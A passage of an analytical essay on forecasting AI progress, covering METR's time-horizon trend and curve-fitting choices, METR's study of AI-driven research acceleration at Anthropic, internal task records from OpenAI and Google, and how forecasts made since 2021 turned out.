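However, the theorem implies that the growth of a product of this kind can only slow down. Each technology's own growth rate falls from the beginning, so the sum of those rates falls too, and the doubling time must keep getting longer. METR's doubling time has got shorter, from about 196 days for the whole period to 89 for models released since 2024. Measurement error may explain some of that, but there is no sign of the steady lengthening that the theorem implies.

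The fitted model avoids this problem because reasoning contributes nothing until OpenAI releases o1, and growth can speed up when a new technology arrives. The theorem describes well how progress slows if inventions stop, but it leaves out the arrival of new technologies, which matters most for whether that slowdown happens.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error in minutes, which is the average of the squared differences between a curve and the measured horizons. The table also gives the square root, which is easier to read as a typical error.

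| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is also the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising that error. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the three product models were fitted by maximising the likelihood of the AI models' results on individual tasks. That is why the splines, which can take almost any shape, have a higher error here than METR's two-parameter exponential. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fair. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it, which favours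 curves with more parameters.

Fitting a curve to logarithms instead of minutes greatly changes how much each model's error counts. *AI Doubling Rate* lists GPT-2's horizon as 2.4 seconds, while Codex-Max's is 173 minutes. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 one minute and Codex-Max 130 minutes. In minutes, the errors are about 1 and 43, so after squaring, the Codex-Max error counts roughly 2,000 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the errors are 4.6 and 0.4 doublings, so the GPT-2 error counts more than 100 times as much.

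Measuring a curve's error in minutes gives almost all the weight to the last few models. For example, an S-curve with a midpoint in June 2025 and a ceiling near 200 minutes, steep enough to match the models of 2024 and 2025, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 10 seconds. METR's old value was 5.4 minutes. The curve is too low by a factor of around 30, but that is a difference of only about five minutes, no more than the curve's typical error. On a logarithmic scale, the curve would fit very badly.

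Judging a curve's fit in minutes rather than logarithms has some merit, because an employer or a government has little use for a curve that describes GPT-2 well and today's models badly. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to both approaches because AI has no scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement. Neither minutes of human working time nor their logarithm is such a scale.

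But the recent values, which contribute most to an error measured in minutes, are also the least certain. METR's interval for Codex-Max on the old tasks runs from 81 to 411 minutes, and GPT-5's from 68 to 281. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the old set had just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where the frontier moved in 2025. A curve that comes within five minutes of such uncertain measurements is mostly fitting noise, and the bend in June 2025 depended on these models.

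### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Better measurements would help, but the problem goes deeper than noise. A logistic curve with ceiling $K$ and midpoint $m$ has a matching exponential, which it follows closely at first:

$$y_{\log} = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(t-m)/\tau}} \qquad\qquad y_{\exp} = K e^{(t-m)/\tau}$$

$\tau$ is the time constant, the time in which the exponential grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is a little over five months. Dividing one curve by the other gives

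$$\frac{y_{\log}}{y_{\exp}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(t-m)/\tau}}$$

which shows how far the S-curve has fallen below the exponential at any time:

| Time before the midpoint | Shortfall from the exponential | Ceiling compared with the current value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 time constants | 2% | 56 times higher |
| 2 time constants | 12% | 8 times higher |
| 1 time constant | 27% | 4 times higher |
| None | 50% | twice as high |

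At the latest pace, four time constants are about 21 months. That long before the S-curve's midpoint, a forecaster would have to detect a 2% shortfall from the exponential, when METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. Ten months before the midpoint, the shortfall is still only 12%. The full record has more information than any one measurement, so a careful analyst might notice the bend somewhat before the midpoint, but much of the warning time would have passed by then.

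Suppose an exponential with no ceiling puts a model at exactly 12 hours. A curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of 1,000 hours would give 11.9 hours, and one with a ceiling of 100 hours would give 10.7. No version of METR's test could separate these, given an interval of 5 to 66 hours. After the exponential doubles three more times, which takes less than a year at the current pace, the three curves give 96, 88 and 49 hours. The early data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling, even though it greatly affects the later values.

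METR gives the same reason for not fitting logistic curves. If the data come only from the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. For example, adding Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model on Ge and colleagues' list, would almost certainly have raised their ceiling considerably.

A good exponential fit is no evidence that growth will continue, because an S-curve would have looked the same so far. For the same reason, the data can't show where a ceiling would be, so a forecaster who expects one needs some other reason to put it at a particular height, such as the cost of computation. Arguments of that kind have failed before, including the claim that the supply of web text would limit pretraining.

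### Does exponential growth need breakthroughs?

Ge and colleagues' best argument is that METR's trend is in effect a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. If each technology levels off, growth continues only as long as researchers find another one in time. Breakthroughs were common over the past decade, they write, but nothing guarantees more. This argument doesn't depend on the date of any inflection point.

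Pretraining stalled but reasoning training kept overall progress going, which supports this account of the past. Extending METR's line in early 2024 would have given a reasonable forecast, but only because OpenAI then released o1, which the line gave no reason to expect.

The paper's model fits later developments less well. Pretraining began to improve again in 2026, and the model cannot account for such a recovery because it gives each component a single S-curve.

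It's also unclear what counts as a breakthrough. In the theorem, the growth rate is roughly the number of technologies that haven't yet levelled off. If a new one arrives whenever an old one fades, that number stays the same and growth remains exponential. The new technologies could be a few famous inventions, such as reasoning models, or hundreds of small improvements to data and training. If they are mostly small, steady growth needs steady research effort and not much luck, but if they are few and large, growth could stop without warning. We can't tell from METR's curve which is the case, and forecasters who disagree about the curve's future are often disagreeing about that.

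### The limits of METR's tasks above 16 hours

For part of 2026, METR could not have detected a plateau. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called even the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated. No task was longer than 30 hours, and in May METR warned about measurements above 16 hours.

METR needs tasks that a model usually fails in order to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the model solves nearly everything, that length lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the success curve. If the chart flattens at that level, it might be only because the test has run out of hard problems. A sudden jump might be just as misleading, because a few lucky successes on the longest tasks can move the estimate by many hours.

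According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't give a time horizon for judgment, so they can't show whether that ability is growing exponentially from a lower level or hardly growing at all.

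Time horizons on companies' internal work are also much shorter than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that take people two to four hours.

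## Test scores and real work in 2026

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. The same month, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using records from OpenAI and Google, that AI could reliably do only research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes or less, and that this limit was rising slowly. Both can be right, because METR mostly measured scores on well-defined tests, while Naam looked at how often AI finished real work without help.

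### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff spent about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, on the study reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training computation, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They also saw staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees.

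The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Extending the old trend would have predicted little more than half of that gain. If a model's time horizon still doubles with each fixed increase in score, this faster rate would cut a doubling time of seven months to less than four.

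The estimate depends a good deal on which models it includes. Anthropic had earlier calculated a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

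| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Range across methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The unreleased models also help distinguish a faster pace from a single jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger. A company that makes such a jump gets future gains early but can't keep adding them at the same rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks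 the newer internal models rule that out.

The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up, which is how Naam interprets its public record. Suppose the best models gain 14 points a year and a company starts the year five points behind them. If it draws level by the end of the year, it has gained 19 points, almost 1.4 times the usual pace, even though the frontier has not sped up. METR also lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

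Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, shows no obvious break of this size. In an earlier post, Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success, using five points per doubling. He got about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The gap implies that Astra scored about seven points more than Sol, which puts it in the high 160s. Extending Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's score in June gives about 166 for September, so Astra was close to the trend. That trend already includes the earlier speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found on three of four measures. Anthropic's unreleased models can't affect a public index until outsiders can test them.

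METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. A large acceleration had seemed unlikely beforehand, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. METR also warns that AECI favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. But AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, which would mean it understates the improvement.

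### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

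ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown competitors how to go faster. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published much more.

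AP reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to models. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of fast progress. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, so the finding was also awkward for the company.

The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. METR published the 1.9 figure with its interval and described where it came from. But the public version omits METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI, the claim people have argued about most.

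### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, although it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is now improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without that use of AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

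Anthropic's employees give much larger figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

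A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the pace of progress requires researchers' work to speed up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

The first step is to separate two sources of growth in capability:

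$$g = g_c + g_a$$

Here $g_c$ is growth from more training computation and $g_a$ is growth from better methods. Suppose each contributes half of total growth and computation keeps growing at its old pace. To double total growth, the contribution from better methods must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original total. If better methods contributed two-thirds to begin with, their contribution must become 2.5 times as large. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for some uncertainty.

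Better methods come from researchers' work $L$ and from the computation $K$ they use to test ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

$$g_a \propto L^{0.5} K^{0.5}$$

If $K$ stays on its old path, doubling the output of better methods takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI now has to multiply researchers' work by about ten. She finds this surprisingly close to the employees' answer of 12, but the agreement adds little evidence if the polls are as weak as METR thinks.

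The calculation also depends heavily on $K$ staying on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. He uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. If both triple, the output of better methods triples, so AI has to multiply researchers' work by only three instead of nine.

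Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. As a rough calculation, if labour and computation grow by the same factor, labour's exponent gives it 55% of the effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR's finding about training computation doesn't resolve this objection, because experiments use computing power too.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have also looked at Anthropic's inputs. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports similar doubts among researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some criticised the study's lack of rigour, and others thought fast-growing spending on computing was driving the gains. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, works at OpenAI.

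The two explanations overlap. Suppose AI agents prepare three times as many experiments and the company triples its computing power to run them. Without the agents, the company would have no good use for much of the new computing power, and most of the experiments would be delayed if it hadn't added that power. The percentage credited to AI then depends on how an analyst divides a joint effect. An analyst could even count money spent on running AI agents as both spending and a contribution from AI.

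A forecaster still needs to know which input could run short. If the pace of progress depends on ever larger budgets, it could fall when investors lose patience, as Leicht feared in 2024. If better AI mainly speeds up research without requiring much more money, progress could continue to accelerate.

The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. An estimate of 1.9 can't settle the question, because its interval includes values above and below two. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's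 July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's and Google's records of real tasks

The records Naam used come from researchers' actual work. In September, OpenAI published a chart of how often its models completed internal research tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Google DeepMind later published a similar chart for a single period. OpenAI's November update then added detail, extended the series and revised the method.

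In the September data, Naam found that OpenAI's models had finished without help only 86% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 minutes. July's results were about the same as the average for January through July. From the later data, he calculated that this 80% task length was 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and nine for Google's.

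| Source | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|
| METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| Naam's estimate from ECI, GPT-5.6 Sol | about 4 hours |
| Naam's estimate from ECI, GPT-6 Astra | about 11 hours |
| OpenAI's research tasks, January to July | about 15 minutes |
| OpenAI's research tasks, November update, adjusted | about 16 minutes |
| Google's internal tasks | about 9 minutes |

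The 16-minute figure includes an adjustment in the models' favour, to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible and software tools that broke down. If a model completes 72 of 100 tasks, but ten of its failures were on tasks that nobody could have done, its success rate on the other 90 is 80%. A higher success rate at each task length means a longer horizon. Naam says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. He mentions no such adjustment for Google, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's models are better.

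Naam calculates that horizons estimated from ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. But a constant gap would only delay progress in real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest pace of one every 3.6 months. His more important claim is that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied, since at that pace it should have more than doubled.

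The 15- and 16-minute figures can't be used to measure that growth, because OpenAI changed its method in between. Even with a consistent method, such records could make progress look slower than it was, because researchers will probably give better models harder jobs, including some they would not have considered delegating before. A 15-minute task from October may therefore be harder than one from January, though we can't tell how much this affects the results. METR avoids this problem by using fixed tasks.

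### Why the task times differ

METR's times come from capable programmers who have usually never seen the code before. An OpenAI researcher who works with the same code every day knows where things are and what tends to break. Naam cites estimates that an expert may be up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR would list as 160 minutes might take such a researcher as little as 16.

If the full factor of ten applied, the gap of 33 would shrink to about three, and Google's to about four. Naam is right that expertise alone doesn't close the gap, but most of the difference in his headline numbers could come from who supplied the times, and uncertainty in the estimates from ECI could account for some of the rest. Messiness is another likely cause, because real research tasks often have unclear goals, and a model can do what the researcher asked without producing what the researcher needed.

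*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* also argues for heavily discounting METR's times because the people METR timed were new to the work. A constant discount would lower every model's horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. But the discount might depend on a task's length. Two tasks that take a newcomer 10 and 20 minutes might differ by more than a factor of two for an expert. AI progress would then be faster on the expert's scale than in METR's trend. The opposite effect is also possible, according to the post, so differences in expertise alone don't explain why OpenAI's horizon grew slowly.

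### How unreliable AI can still speed up research

A model that fails one in five 16-minute tasks may sound useless for longer work. If a three-hour project were a chain of 11 such tasks and the model could never recover from a mistake, it would succeed only 9% of the time:

$$0.8^{11} \approx 0.09$$

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Apparently, either the agents notice and correct many of their own errors, or most of their failures come from a few tasks they can't do at all. The 80% horizon is therefore a good measure of how long an agent can be trusted to work unchecked, but not of the longest job worth giving it.

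Suppose a researcher gives an agent a two-hour task that it has a 46% chance of completing, and needs 15 minutes to check the result. If a failed attempt is worthless and the researcher has to do the work after all, the average time is

$$15 + 0.54 \times 120 \approx 80 \text{ minutes}$$

The researcher works 1.5 times as fast with the agent, even though it fails more than half the time. The gain would be larger if the failed attempts were partly useful or if the researcher ran several agents at once, and smaller if the researcher didn't notice some of the agent's mistakes.

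Anthropic employees told METR that research was faster mainly because AI assisted them, and that AI had done little fully autonomous work so far. Naam describes an Anthropic chart that shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none on its own. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

The two sets of evidence support different forecasts about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that then do the same. Cotra argues that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Naam estimates that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and he expects very rapid progress without an intelligence explosion. METR saw no major bottleneck that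 would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

OpenAI's records are a good reason to doubt the fastest scenario, in which the process runs without people. That would require long chains of reliable work, and AI at OpenAI was still reliable only on short tasks. The records are a weaker reason to expect progress to slow down, since people can remain in charge and still work much faster.

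### Activity, output and use

Code volume is the easiest output to count and probably the most misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude writes much of the code, while engineers direct and review it. The company says the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality.

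METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold faster pace covers different dates and includes causes other than AI, so it can't be compared exactly with the growth in code. Still, writing eight times as much code evidently did not make the models improve anywhere near eight times as fast. Engineers also have to decide what to build, wait for experiments and find out why they failed, and those steps may have sped up much less.

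Outside the AI companies, the evidence is less clear. In February 2026, METR reported that newer models seemed to speed developers up, unlike the tools in its earlier experiment, but that its trial design was no longer reliable.

Customers also have to wait for new models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of the models in METR's study between July and October and had not released any of them. Its researchers could use such models while its customers had only older ones. The public may therefore see no change for months, even if capability is accelerating inside a company.

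## How published forecasts since 2021 turned out

People still dispute how much AI sped up in 2026, but anyone can check a forecast with a number and a deadline. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 mostly expected far too little progress. By 2025 they predicted benchmark scores a year ahead fairly accurately but badly underestimated revenue. Some of the boldest predictions about automation had deadlines that were too early.

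### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest with cash prizes. Competitors predicted scores on four benchmarks, and the organisers combined their answers. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3% that month. The forecasters had not expected such a score until 2025.

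A trend fitted to earlier MATH scores would have missed this too. Google trained a large general model further on mathematical text and had it write out its working. The model attempted each problem many times, and Google graded its most common answer.

Chinchilla beat the same contest's MMLU forecasts by more than a year. But the forecasters were too optimistic about how well image classifiers would score on a test with deliberately altered pictures, so they weren't simply pessimistic about AI.

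In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions and then debated them in teams. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median AI expert gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level results in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

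Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions, where predicting little change often works, and that habit may have hurt them here. The experts' forecasts were better but still much too low. The institute's newer panel may also be forecasting too low, since a model had almost reached the time horizon its experts predicted for December 2026 before its survey closed in the spring.

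### What Marcus predicted

Gary Marcus's March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" is now a standard example of a failed forecast. The text is more cautious than the title and gives no score or date. Marcus wrote that deep learning might already be running into the limits of scaling and might be approaching diminishing returns. He pointed out that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them, and that they might not hold forever. He thought reliable AI would have to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

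The article was very badly timed as a warning of an imminent slowdown, since Minerva followed three months later and GPT-4 a year later. His claim about comprehension is much harder to grade, because he didn't say what result would prove him wrong.

Two months later, Marcus made a better forecast, one specific enough to grade. He offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five tasks that he thought AI would still fail in 2029, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. Musk would have won if AI managed three of the five, but he didn't take the bet.

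### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the time OpenAI announced o3, 421 survey respondents predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median predictions with the results. The table also includes two forecasts that an analyst at Epoch AI published in early 2025.

| Measure | Starting value | Survey median | Analyst | Result |
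|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 75% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 90% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | – | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | – | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | – | $30.4 billion |
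| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | – | 0.6% |

The survey's median forecasts did well on benchmarks, with Cybench as the main exception. Some respondents had the advantage of newer results, because o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 72% while the survey was open.

The analyst converted computation into time. If training methods become twice as efficient every five months, ten times more computation is worth about 17 months of better methods. Adding the ten months left in 2025 gave more than two years' worth of progress by December. But the analyst assumed that the leading companies were about to release models trained with at least ten times GPT-4's computation, and OpenAI probably used much less than that for GPT-5.

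The analyst also thought that two more years of progress would probably not be enough for AI to act independently and stay coherent over long tasks. That was too pessimistic for programming. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes tens of thousands of programmers discovering in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could handle significant projects alone. The analyst's doubts look more justified outside programming. Wiblin also describes a café in Stockholm that the company Andon Labs put under AI management. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

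The survey's biggest miss was revenue. Part of the error came from the starting value, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The companies' combined revenue rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. It then grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting value.

The organisers recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, and half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The respondents were probably more bullish about AI than almost any other group, yet they underestimated its sales by half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the year about as accurately as those who expected them later, so a good one-year record is weak evidence of who is right about 2030.

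### AI 2027 and an executive's deadline

A scenario is harder to grade than a survey because it makes many linked predictions. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. The group graded the first months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

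The scenario varied a lot in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

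The overall grade also depends on how the group averages the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. The group had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had scored poorly, and some computing-power predictions, so the higher grade doesn't show that reality was catching up with the scenario. The group also listed clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had hardly moved.

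These grades apply to the scenario, in which AI progresses faster than its authors expected. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that they expected a superhuman programmer to arrive about a year and a half later than in the scenario. So progress at 75% of the scenario's pace may be a fairly good result for their actual forecasts, even if it is a poor one for the scenario.

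In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Wiblin reports that in mid-2026, after both deadlines had passed, Anthropic put Claude's share of its own merged code at 80%, even though few companies had more reason to use AI for programming. Amodei was right that AI would soon write most of the code at some companies, but wrong about when. Although he had better access to unreleased models than almost any outside forecaster, this evidently did not make his timing reliable.

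### Expected dates that moved back and forth

Forecasts of when AI will match general human ability are much less stable than forecasts of next year's test scores. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected date for a strong form of AGI was July 2031 at the start of 2025. Wiblin reports that a year later it was November 2033. By July 2026, Metaculus's own list showed October 2032.

Members of the AI Futures Project also reversed direction. They pushed their forecasts later during 2025, but in the first three months of 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

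AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons for the change. New measurements suggested that METR's time horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year. At his assumed doubling time of four months, the lower estimate alone brings the date forward by about six months.

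In a January 2026 episode of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, host Wiblin explained why people's timelines had lengthened. One of his main arguments was that reasoning models had improved mostly by using more computation per answer, which would soon become too expensive. In July he called that episode possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. A new analysis had found that AI still completed METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. He now expected AGI about a year sooner.

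Wiblin also discusses the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later compared the changes in his profession to an earthquake. Karpathy had changed his mind about the tools, but we can't infer from this whether he also changed when he expects AGI.

Researchers' forecasts have moved even further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Forecasts have swung more than capability itself. The record score on Epoch AI's index rose from 142.7 in December 2024 to 155.1 a year later, while Metaculus forecasters pushed their date back by more than two years.

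### A straight line on the capabilities index

A simple rule would have predicted GPT-6 Astra's overall score well. GPT-5 scored 150 points in August 2025, and adding 14 or 15 points a year gives 165 or 166 for 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Astra. Astra scored 167. Epoch AI's trend line gives 165.3 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8.

This is partly hindsight, because Epoch AI fitted its line to models released up to June 2026. A forecaster in August 2025 would have had to choose a starting point for the line, and the choice matters:

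| Line drawn to GPT-5 from | Released | Points per year | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.9 | 160.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.7 | 169.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 14.8 | 165.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 11.5 | 162.3 |

Starting with o1-mini, the first reasoning model to set a record, gives a very good forecast. That choice could be justified in August 2025 because reasoning training had changed how companies improved their models. But someone who wanted the longest possible history would have started with GPT-4, and their forecast would have been more than six points too low.

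A fairer test is the forecast Ajeya Cotra published in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She predicted a record of 169 by the end of the year. She noted that the top score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast was essentially a straight line. Astra came within two points of 169 with almost four months left, so her forecast may turn out slightly low, but probably not by much.

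Her other forecasts from the same day were less accurate. She expected METR's longest 50% time horizon to be 24 hours at the end of 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that forecast already looked clearly too conservative by early March, and METR has since estimated Astra's time horizon at about a work week. She also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December. By July, according to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for over $200 billion.

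The index is easier to predict because it combines dozens of benchmarks, so an unexpected jump on one has little effect on the total. On a single benchmark, a small error in the index can become a large error in the score. Take an imaginary test with a difficulty of 165 and the same slope as ARC-AGI, 0.21. At the two ends of Epoch AI's interval, the expected scores are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.21(162.0-165)}} \approx 35\% \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.21(170.8-165)}} \approx 77\%$$

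A forecaster who predicted the index correctly could still not have said whether Astra would fail or solve most of these problems. Work such as running a café is even harder to predict from the index.

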